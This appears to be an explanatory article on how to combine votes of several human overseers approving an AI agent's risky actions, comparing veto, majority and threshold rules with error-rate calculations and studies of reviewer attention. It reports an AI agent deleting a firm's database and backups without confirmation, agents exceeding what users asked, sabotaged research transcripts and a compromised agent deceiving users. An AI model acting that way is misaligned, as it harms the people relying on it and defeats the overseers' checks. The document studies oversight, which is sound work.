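# Combining the judgments of several human overseers who disagree about an AI agent's action

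## The decision, the rules and the two kinds of mistake

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, moving money, sending messages or editing records. Organisations that deploy agents often require human approval for the riskier actions. The agent prepares the action and waits while a person, called an overseer, reads the request and approves or blocks it. Some organisations ask several overseers about the same action, since any one of them may be careless or badly informed. The overseers sometimes disagree, so a rule has to turn their answers into one decision. The rule might let any single overseer block the action, follow the majority, or give some overseers' votes more weight than others'. The choice of rule affects how many harmful actions get through and how much useful work the overseers hold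 up, and reducing one usually increases the other.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database and backups to an AI agent that needed nobody's approval to delete them. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them during a routine task. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent did not ask for confirmation first. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, though PocketOS later recovered the data. The Financial Times also blamed AI for a brief interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025. Amazon denies this and blames misconfigured access controls, but it has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). The Stack pointed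 out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the review covers access by an agent. The term "peer review" also leaves open what happens when two peers disagree.

People cannot review everything an agent does. In the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) consider it impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an agent could read data freely but would need one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, to delete data or make a financial transaction. If organisations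 follow this advice, the requests that reach a panel of overseers will be fairly rare, and wrong decisions on them will have serious consequences.

### Five ways a request can end

The action is either safe or harmful, even if nobody knows which at the time of the vote. The overseers as a group either approve it or block it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseers approve | Overseers block |
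|---|---|---|
| **Action is safe and useful** | The work goes ahead | False block |
| **Action is harmful** | False approval | The harm does not happen |

A false approval is a harmful action that the panel of overseers lets through, and a false block is a safe and useful action that the panel stops. Both terms describe the panel's decision, so if one overseer mistakenly votes for a harmful action but the others outvote that person, there is no false approval.

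The fifth outcome is that no decision comes in time, and the agent waits while overseers are asleep, on holiday or undecided. A two-day wait is a loss even if everyone eventually approves the request. *Paralysis* is the combined loss from false blocks, deadlocks and waiting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which human review of consequential actions reduces risk but also reduces speed and the system's ability to grow.

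An approval system needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) sets out an approval process for companies in which an action that times out either terminates or stays on hold, as the organisation prefers. Actual products differ more widely. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes a feature of the company's payments service that covers refunds and payouts by AI agents. If nobody approves a request within 14 days, it expires and the action is blocked. AWS also recommends blocking as the usual fallback, and warns that without any time limit an agent can stall indefinitely. According to *Exec approvals*, part of the manual for the open-source agent OpenClaw, operators can choose what happens when the agent needs permission and can reach no one. They can block the command, allow it only if it is on a list of permitted commands, or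 allow it regardless. The default is to block. Frontegg's *Approval flows*, the manual for a product that controls agents' access to company tools, includes the opposite option, a timer that approves any request still pending after a set period, such as 120 minutes. Frontegg advises customers to keep the timer off for high-risk actions.

The default for overseers who don't respond is part of the voting rule, because it changes how many of the others must approve an action. Suppose two of three overseers must approve, and one is away. If silence counts as a block, both of the others must approve, so either can stop the action alone. If silence counts as approval, only one of them must approve. If all three are away, such as over a long weekend, the default alone decides, so even a strict panel provides no check if silence becomes approval when a timer runs out.

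### The rules

Most rules in use are versions of the *threshold rule*, written k of n, which lets the action go ahead if at least k of the n overseers approve. When everyone answers, n − k + 1 blocks are enough to stop it. Under two of three, for instance, two blocks stop the action.

The *veto rule*, also called unanimity, sets k equal to n, so any one overseer can block the action. The *majority rule* requires more than half to approve, such as two of three or three of five. The most lenient rule, k = 1, lets the action through on a single approval. Frontegg's product has a field for the minimum number of approvers at each step, which defaults to 1. If a customer adds eligible approvers without changing that default, more people can approve the agent's action, but it still needs only one approval.

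A *weighted rule* gives each overseer's vote a weight, adds up the weights of those who approve and compares the sum with a threshold. It is the same as a threshold rule when the weights are equal, but unequal weights can give overseers different powers. For example, if a database administrator has a weight of 2, two colleagues have a weight of 1 each and the required total is 3, the action needs approval from the administrator and at least one colleague. The administrator therefore has a veto, while the colleagues can stop the action only if both block it.

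Small differences in wording matter too. Flero's *Multi-party approvals*, draft documentation from a small vendor, describes approval by any one approver, all of them, a majority or a chosen number. The majority setting passes a request when more approvers approve than reject. Read literally, this would let an action through if two of five approvers approved, one rejected and two had not answered. The majority rule defined above would require a third approval.

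A rule can also have a third result, *escalation*, which passes the request to another person or body. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for authorising agents' changes to computing systems, sets separate thresholds for approval and rejection and lets certain evaluators veto a request. It escalates any request that reaches neither threshold and that nobody vetoes. For example, if there are five evaluators and a request needs four approvals to pass or three rejections to be refused, a vote of three to two in favour with no veto leads to escalation. The evaluators in this design may be software, since human review appears separately as an extra safeguard for riskier changes, but the counting would be the same for people.

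### Error rates and stakes

Predicting what a rule will do requires two numbers for each overseer. The *safe-approval rate*, p_S, is the chance that the overseer approves a safe action. The *harmful-approval rate*, p_H, is the chance that the overseer approves a harmful action, and 1 − p_H is the detection rate. A perfect overseer would have p_S = 1 and p_H = 0. Neither number means much alone, because an overseer can get a perfect safe-approval rate by approving everything or a perfect detection rate by blocking everything.

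In the example used throughout, three overseers judge an agent's requests to change a production database. Each approves 90% of the safe requests (p_S = 0.9) and 30% of the harmful ones (p_H = 0.3), and 1 request in 100 is harmful. These figures are invented for illustration. Of 1,000 requests, 10 are harmful and 990 are safe. One overseer working alone would on average approve 3 of the harmful requests and block 99 of the safe ones. Requiring more of the overseers to approve a request reduces false approvals and increases false blocks.

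Ninety-nine false blocks against three false approvals looks lopsided, but the counts say little until someone puts a price on each. Three ruined databases may well cost more than 99 postponed changes. The *stakes ratio*, B, combines the prices with how common harm is:

B = (share of harmful requests × loss from one) ÷ (share of safe requests × gain from one)

If 1 request in 100 is harmful, B is 1 when a harmful action does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, and 10 when it does 990 times as much. A is the share of safe requests that a panel approves, and H is the share of harmful requests it approves. The average benefit of using the panel instead of blocking everything is proportional to A − B × H. A stricter rule lowers both A and H, and is worth adopting when B times the fall in H is larger than the fall in A.

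For the lone overseer in the example, A is 0.9 and H is 0.3, so the benefit is positive only if B is below 3, which means the loss from a harmful change is less than 297 times the gain from a safe one. Above that ratio, the organisation would do better to forbid the agent to make such changes than to rely on this one person's approval. The calculation leaves out delay and the overseers' working time, both of which count against asking more people.

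### Facts and values

Suppose two overseers disagree about a change to the database. One approves it because she believes this morning's backup is complete, and the other blocks it because he believes it is not. They want the same thing, but one of them is wrong about the backup. Now suppose both know the backup is sound, and they agree that the change will save the engineers a week of work but lock customers out for an hour on Saturday. She runs the engineering team and still approves, while he handles customer complaints and still blocks. Nothing they could learn about the backup would resolve this disagreement, because they want different things.

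When overseers disagree about facts, the better rule is the one that more often reaches the right answer. When they disagree about values, there may be no answer that is right for everyone, so the rule should be fair in whose wishes it counts and how much. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same distinction when it describes the theory of accurate voting as "epistemic rather than procedural". That theory assumes that a fact independent of the vote makes one answer correct, and p_S and p_H depend on the same assumption. If overseers cannot agree on what "harmful" means, there is no correct answer to measure errors against.

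Real disagreements are often mixed, and attitudes to risk are a good example. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), three simulated reviewers with different personas labelled the same 125 agent actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The persona described as pragmatic called 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one only 45, and they disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept. This is weak evidence about human panels, especially as the labels "pragmatic" and "cautious" suggest that the designers built the difference in, but it does show how people who agree on the facts could still split. Two overseers may agree that a change has a 2% chance of corrupting customer records but vote differently because one of them thinks corrupted records are a worse disaster, which in effect means they are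 using different stakes ratios.

An organisation can remove some of this disagreement by setting the ratio itself and asking its overseers only how likely harm is. It can at least make the question clear. Many group decisions suffer from an ambiguous question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey. Its example is a presidential election, in which voters could be choosing either the candidate who would best serve the public good or the one who best satisfies their preferences. An "Approve" button is ambiguous in the same way if one overseer takes it to mean "this is safe" and another takes it to mean "I want this".

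### Condorcet's jury theorem

When overseers disagree about a fact, a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785 gives a reason to ask more people. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose also that each voter is right with the same probability, greater than one half (competence), and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows, for odd numbers of voters, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and 68% with five.

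Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote. The other votes then cancel out, leaving one deciding voter, who is right with probability p. The two new voters correct a wrong decision if the deciding voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p) × p², and they overturn a correct decision if the deciding voter was right and both of them are wrong, which has probability p × (1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p is above one half.

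By the same argument, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so the best panel is a single person.

The usual premise of competence is too easy to satisfy when overseers are approving agents' actions. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, an overseer who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time but catches no harmful requests. A stricter version of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey also covers, requires each voter to do better than one half in each possible state of the world, which here means p_S above one half and p_H below it. The three overseers in the example meet this requirement, since they are right about 90% of safe requests and 70% of harmful ones. But if tiredness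 raised the share of harmful requests they each approve to 60%, a majority of the three would approve about 65% of them, more than any one overseer would alone, even though all three might still judge safe requests very well.

The theorem also covers only majority rule. It shows that a larger panel deciding by majority makes fewer mistakes, but not whether another threshold would be better when a false approval is hundreds of times as harmful as a false block. A secret ballot does not guarantee that the overseers' judgments are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that voters who never influence one another may still share the same evidence, and so tend to be right or wrong together. For example, three overseers in separate rooms who read the same summary written by the agent can all miss the same omission.

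## How reliably one person judges an agent's action

Each overseer in the running example catches 70% of harmful requests, but that figure is invented. In most tests that showed people harmful requests, they stopped a smaller share. The largest test concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission by default before running commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with auto mode, an automated check that decides which actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

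### One dangerous command in a coding session

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in an environment set up for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

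The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, so their average harmful-approval rate (p_H) was about 0.86. With this many testers, chance could have moved that rate by only about two percentage points either way. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved, and it let through 6 that they blocked. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

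The testers had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. People may reasonably worry less about damaging an environment they know exists only for a study. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful than usual, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. Their expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart caption, and someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command.

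A bigger gap is that Anthropic did not report how often the testers blocked safe commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would have scored about as well. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers did the same, they were four to five times as likely to block the dangerous command as an ordinary one, so at least some of them were reading. After 50 prompts, though, they blocked the dangerous command only 5% of the time, close to the 3% assumed for ordinary commands. Anthropic measured the automated check's false blocks separately. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped.

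Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study cannot establish whether one person in seven would catch nearly all such commands or everyone would catch about one in seven. Testing an organisation's staff and appointing the most vigilant as overseers would help only in the first case.

Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Its evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion as the tester study. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because an AI model graded the harm.

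The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant prompts lead people to approve without thinking, but pointed out that the check would still have missed 11% of the commands. He asked for independent confirmation only of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, which the tester study did not cover. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on 128 requests whose scope or risk was deliberately ambiguous. Overseers are most likely to disagree about requests like these. Anthropic's testers had an easier task because they saw only clearly dangerous commands.

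### Approval rates and detection rates

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic argues that this rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show it, because if 1 request in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 99%. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each judge 990 safe requests and 10 harmful ones.

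| Reviewer | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 990 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Careful | 969 | 1 | 97% | 90% |
| Careless | 961 | 9 | 97% | 10% |
| Approves everything | 990 | 10 | 100% | 0% |

The careful and careless reviewers both approve 970 requests, but the careful reviewer stops nine harmful actions and the careless one stops only one. The approval rate depends almost entirely on safe requests because they are so much more common. If 1% of requests are harmful and users approve 97% of all requests, their safe-approval rate (p_S) must lie between about 0.97 and 0.98, but p_H could be anything from 0 to 1. To measure p_H, somebody has to know which requests were harmful. An organisation can plant harmful requests, as the vendor did, or wait to see which approved actions cause damage, but waiting allows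 that damage to happen.

The same problem affects evidence that reviewers become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient overall. But the study had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved over that time, reviewers would have been right to approve more of it with fewer comments. The change was also modest, at a quarter of a standard deviation according to a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical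 Metrics* (2026).

### Plans and permissions

Users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse the agent. One explanation is that the two decisions require different knowledge. To judge a plan, users need to know whether it is what they want done, which they know better than anyone, but to judge a permission prompt well, they have to work out what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, although approving it allows whatever code the file contains.

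There are other explanations. Plans may deserve rejection more often, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind. Users may also reject a plan to ask for changes, which wastes little work because the agent has not started. They probably also see fewer plans than permission prompts, which can number in the hundreds a day. The 39% is a rejection rate, so it has the same limitation as the 97%, and nobody knows how many bad plans the users approved.

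An experiment that kept the requests the same and changed only what reviewers saw gives better evidence. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the filename is unremarkable, but the agent copied raw invoice records into the file several steps earlier.

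Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55.0% of the harmful requests and 91.7% of the safe ones. Adding the exact details of the action reduced harmful approvals to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events reduced them to 32.5%. The last version presented the same facts as the log but also showed how the earlier steps led to the result of the pending action. Its reviewers approved 24.2% of the harmful requests and 85.8% of the safe ones. Adding information reduced harmful approvals more than reorganising the log did, and with only 20 reviewers per version, the improvement from reorganising could easily be due to chance.

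Reviewers took longer to decide with better information, with a median of 33 seconds for the last version and 16 for the ordinary prompt. Out of 120 harmful and 120 safe requests, they approved 37 fewer harmful ones but also 7 fewer safe ones. Leaving aside reading time, the last version is better whenever the stakes ratio B is above about 0.19, so harmful requests need not be especially damaging to justify using it.

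### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that sets in when people have to approve one request after another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the person approving is usually trying to do their own work at the same time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, even when it looks like growing trust. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

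*Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026) only simulated this decline and left measuring it in people to future work. Its simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional request. When that number was 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw every request. Only 42% got through if the reviewer saw 64% of requests, even though some dangerous actions then skipped review. Reviewing everything was less safe in the simulation because the routine requests made the reviewer less reliable at catching dangerous ones.

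The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is evidence of such a decline, but it also suggests that the simulation's starting point was far too optimistic. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired, so shorter sessions could solve only a small part of the problem. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because each tester was shown one dangerous command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. Anthropic did not report how the vendor chose when to show it, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

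An obvious mistake by the agent may restore an overseer's attention for a while. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code which passed the checks provided. The participants fixed 28 of 71 of these hidden faults. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small. Over the whole study, people did no better after a visible failure than before one, so any effect was probably short-lived.

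Asking a person about fewer actions may not by itself make their judgments more reliable. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set rules for which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about, which cut the average number of prompts to 10.9. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, the second group approved it 66.8% of the time and the first group 40.3%. However, the second group saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, so the two rates may cover different mixes of actions.

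### Which detection rate to expect

Yan's first group blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, while 94.1% of the necessary ones went ahead. Going beyond the request is not always harmful. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce their trip publicly. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked 68% of the actions that went too far. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, if only 1% of the assignments had contained sabotage, 98 of every 100 flags would have been false alarms.

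| What people were judging | Harmful share | Detection rate | Safe-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts during coding work | One planted per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Agent requests, ordinary prompt | Half | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Agent requests, fullest information | Half | 75.8% | 85.8% |
| An assistant's everyday actions | 7 in 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Transcripts of AI safety research | About half | 54.5% | 65.3% |

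Two differences may explain much of why Anthropic's testers did far worse than the reviewers in the other studies. First, reviewing was a side task for them but the main task in the other studies. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also found that people busy with something else did badly when a compromised agent deceived them. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong after a single general warning at the start, and 25.0% did when an alert interrupted them. Second, danger was rare in Anthropic's sessions but common in the other studies, whose reviewers therefore had good reason to stay alert. Hossain and colleagues caution that habit may become the main danger where violations are rare.

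A panel that reviews an agent's riskiest requests falls in between. Its members are assigned to review and see few enough requests to read each one, but most of those requests will still be safe. None of these studies tested people in that position. Anthropic does not treat its testers' 13.6% as the limit of what careful people can do. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it conceded in an earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks every action carefully.

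The running example's p_H of 0.3 is therefore optimistic but achievable for attentive overseers with good information. With an ordinary prompt, the measured value was 0.55, which is above one half, so adding people under majority rule makes detection worse. An organisation that has not tested its own overseers with planted requests should check that its voting rule would be acceptable at 0.55, and at 0.86 if the overseers review between other tasks.

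## How the number of approvals required shifts the errors

An organisation that has estimated how often its overseers approve safe and harmful actions can calculate how a panel of them would perform with any number of required approvals. The calculation below assumes that the overseers are equally good and make mistakes independently. Neither assumption is exactly true of real people, but this is the natural place to start.

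### The chance that enough overseers approve

Suppose three overseers each independently approve a certain kind of action with probability p. All three approve with probability p³. The chance that the first two approve and the third blocks is p²(1 − p), and any of the three could be the one who blocks, so the chance of exactly two approvals is 3p²(1 − p). If the action needs only two approvals, it goes ahead in either case, so the panel approves it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

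The same reasoning works for a panel of any size. The chance that exactly j of n overseers approve is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people from n. A k-of-n rule lets the action through if j is k or more, so:

Chance that the panel approves = the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Substituting p_S for p in the formula gives A, the panel's approval rate for safe actions, and substituting p_H gives H, its approval rate for harmful actions.

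The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) used this formula in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* to study how organisations choose projects when everyone involved makes mistakes. They call rejecting a good project a Type I error and accepting a bad one a Type II error. For an agent's actions, these are false blocks and false approvals. Their β, which measures how bad the available projects are, is the stakes ratio B.

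In the running example, each overseer approves 90% of safe requests and 30% of harmful ones, and 10 requests in every 1,000 are harmful. The formula gives these results:

| Rule | Safe requests approved | Harmful requests approved | False blocks per 1,000 requests | False approvals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 90.0% | 30.0% | 99 | 3.0 |
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 1 | 6.6 |
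| 2 of 3 (majority) | 97.2% | 21.6% | 28 | 2.2 |
| 3 of 3 (veto) | 72.9% | 2.7% | 268 | 0.3 |

A majority of three makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one overseer alone, because one person's mistake no longer decides the result. The veto rule prevents about nine in ten of the lone overseer's false approvals, but it blocks more than a quarter of the safe requests. If one approval is enough, three overseers let through more than twice as many harmful requests as one would alone, because a single mistaken approval lets a request through.

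### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold from two approvals to three changes the outcome only for requests that receive exactly two. To decide whether to raise it, an organisation therefore needs to know how many of those requests are safe and how many are harmful. For 1,000 requests in the example, the averages are:

| Approvals received | Safe requests | Harmful requests | Safe requests for each harmful one |
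|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 721.7 | 0.27 | 2,673 |
| 2 | 240.6 | 1.89 | 127 |
| 1 | 26.7 | 4.41 | 6 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.43 | 0.3 |

Among requests with exactly two approvals, 127 are safe for each harmful one. Allowing these requests is better if a harmful action does less than 127 times as much damage as a safe one does good, and blocking them is better if it does more. The other rows work the same way. If we ignore the effort of reviewing, requiring one approval is best when the damage is between about 0.3 and 6 times the benefit. A majority is best from about 6 to 127 times, and a veto from about 127 to 2,673. Above 2,673, even unanimous approval is too weak as evidence of safety, and the organisation should block every such request without asking the panel.

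For example, suppose a safe database change is worth $200 and a harmful one costs $100,000. The loss is 500 times the gain, so each overseer should have a veto. If a harmful change cost $1 million, the ratio would be 5,000 and the agent should not make these changes, at least with these overseers.

Sah and Stiglitz state the general condition using two ratios. The first, q = p_S ÷ p_H, is how many times likelier an overseer is to approve a safe action than a harmful one. The second, r = (1 − p_S) ÷ (1 − p_H), compares the chances of a block in the same way. In the example, q is 3 and r is 1/7. Requests that receive exactly k approvals and n − k blocks are q^k × r^(n − k) times as common among safe requests as among harmful ones, so k is the best threshold when:

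q^(k − 1) × r^(n − k + 1) ≤ B ≤ q^k × r^(n − k)

For a veto, k equals n, and the lower limit becomes r × q^(n − 1). With three overseers this is 1/7 × 9, or about 1.29. Multiplying by 99, the number of safe requests for each harmful one, gives the 127 above. Sah and Stiglitz set no upper limit for the veto, because they assume that at least one of the rules is worth using. Without that assumption the limit is q^n, which is 27 here, or 2,673 after multiplying by 99.

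They also find that majority rule is best when B equals 1 and each person is as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one. If B is above 1 and people are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, the best threshold is at least half the panel. Reviewers of AI agents seem to make errors in this direction. In all four sets of results in the previous section that include both rates, they were more likely to approve a harmful action than to block a safe one. For an odd-sized panel of such reviewers, a rule more lenient than majority is never best when B is above 1.

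In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations in which everyone must approve a project with those in which one approval is enough. They considered the conditions that favour requiring only one approval more plausible. A firm that turns down a good investment may lose about as much as one that makes a bad investment. Requests usually reach a panel overseeing an agent because a mistake could do serious harm, so the presumption in favour of a single approval does not carry over.

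Few organisations know these numbers precisely. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 100, the veto would be best when a harmful action does between about 1,300 and 27,000 times as much harm as a safe one does good, roughly ten times the previous limits. A rough estimate may still be good enough, because neighbouring limits in the example's table differ by a factor of 21 (q ÷ r). An organisation that misjudges the ratio of harm to good by a factor of ten will therefore choose a threshold at most one step away from the best.

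### Larger panels

Adding overseers without changing the threshold, the number of approvals required, makes a panel more lenient. If the example's two-of-three rule became two of five, the share of harmful requests approved would rise from 21.6% to 47.2%. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best threshold rises with the size of the panel, but by less than one approval for each person added. The increase is more than half an approval per person when people are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. In the example, it is about 0.64, or roughly two approvals for every three extra overseers.

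A larger panel can be nearly as safe as a small one with vetoes while blocking much less work. A panel of five that requires four approvals allows 91.9% of safe requests and 3.1% of harmful ones, whereas a panel of three that requires all three allows 72.9% and 2.7%. Out of 1,000 requests, the larger panel blocks about 81 safe ones instead of 268, and the average number of harmful ones it allows is 0.31 instead of 0.27. With five overseers, four approvals is the best requirement when a harmful action does between about 55 and 1,146 times as much harm as a safe one does good. That covers much of the range in which a panel of three would need a veto.

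The two extra overseers also have to read every request, which adds 2,000 reviews to avoid about 188 false blocks, or about 11 reviews for each. This is worthwhile if a blocked database change holds up a team for days, but not if the agent can rephrase the request and try again. Review costs are central to the analysis by Sah and Stiglitz, who point out that without them an organisation could make decisions as accurate as it liked by enlarging the committee. When an additional member costs more, the best committee is smaller and requires fewer approvals.

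An organisation can avoid some of this work by asking its overseers one at a time and stopping as soon as the remaining answers cannot change the result. The decisions are the same as if everyone had voted, although asking people in turn usually takes longer. For the example's 1,000 requests, three overseers who all vote carry out 3,000 reviews. Stopping early reduces this to about 2,700 under a veto, 2,180 under majority rule and 1,120 if one approval is enough. The veto saves the least because most requests are safe and most safe requests go to all three overseers. Under majority rule, the third overseer reviews a request only when the first two disagree.

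### When most overseers miss the danger

The next table shows the share of harmful requests that a panel of three would approve at three detection rates: the running example's, the 45% measured with Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt, and the 13.6% measured in Anthropic's coding test. The overseers' mistakes are still assumed to be independent.

| Each overseer catches | One alone | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 (majority) | 3 of 3 (veto) |
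|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| 45% | 55% | 91% | 57% | 17% |
| 13.6% | 86% | 99.7% | 95% | 64% |

At the lowest detection rate, one person lets through 86% of dangerous commands, a majority of three lets through 95%, and a majority of five would let through 98%. At least one of the three would notice the danger about 36% of the time, but in most of those cases (30% of all dangerous commands) only one would notice, and the other two would outvote that person. Majority rule filters out whatever only a minority of overseers do, so it removes mistakes when most overseers judge correctly and warnings when most miss the danger.

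Giving every overseer a veto always reduces false approvals if their mistakes are independent, but here it does so slowly. Each additional person multiplies the share of dangerous commands that get through by 0.864. Three people would let through 64%, and ten would let through 23%. It would take about 16 people to match the 11% that Anthropic's automated check missed. If each of them also blocked 3% of safe commands, the rate assumed earlier for the testers, the group would block 39% of them. An earlier version of the automated check blocked 0.4% of real actions.

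Large panels could in principle do well even with such inattentive members. Sah and Stiglitz observe that a committee's decisions approach perfection as it grows, provided that the required share of approvals lies between p_H and p_S. The majority threshold of one half lies between them in the running example. If p_H is 0.864 and p_S is 0.97, the panel has to require approval from about nine members in ten. A panel of 100 that required 93 approvals would let through 3% of dangerous commands and 99% of safe ones. A panel that large is impractical for approving shell commands, but the calculation shows that the threshold should depend on how the overseers behave and need not be one half.

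Giving each overseer better information can help more than adding votes. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, then at the rates Hossain and colleagues measured for an ordinary prompt, a panel of three with vetoes is worth trusting only when a harmful action does less than about 460 times as much harm as a safe one does good. With the rates for their fullest version, that limit rises to about 4,400, and the limit for a majority vote rises from about 51 to 230. These limits are approximate because the groups of reviewers were small.

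### Two readers for each mammogram

Nobody appears to have measured how panels overseeing AI agents perform under different voting rules. The closest comparison is breast cancer screening. In many countries, two specialists, known as readers, examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A reader who sees something suspicious asks to recall the woman for further tests. Fewer than 1 woman in 100 turns out to have cancer, so the danger is rare, as in the running example.

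When two readers examine a mammogram, recalling the woman corresponds to blocking an agent's action, and clearing her corresponds to approving it. A missed cancer is therefore like a false approval, and recalling a healthy woman is like a false block. If either reader can have her recalled, both must clear her, which is the veto rule. If the clinic recalls her only when both readers ask, one clearance is enough, as in the one-of-two rule. Many programmes instead use arbitration, in which someone else settles the disagreement. In the Australian programme described in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, a third, highly experienced reader decides, so the result is the majority view of three readers.

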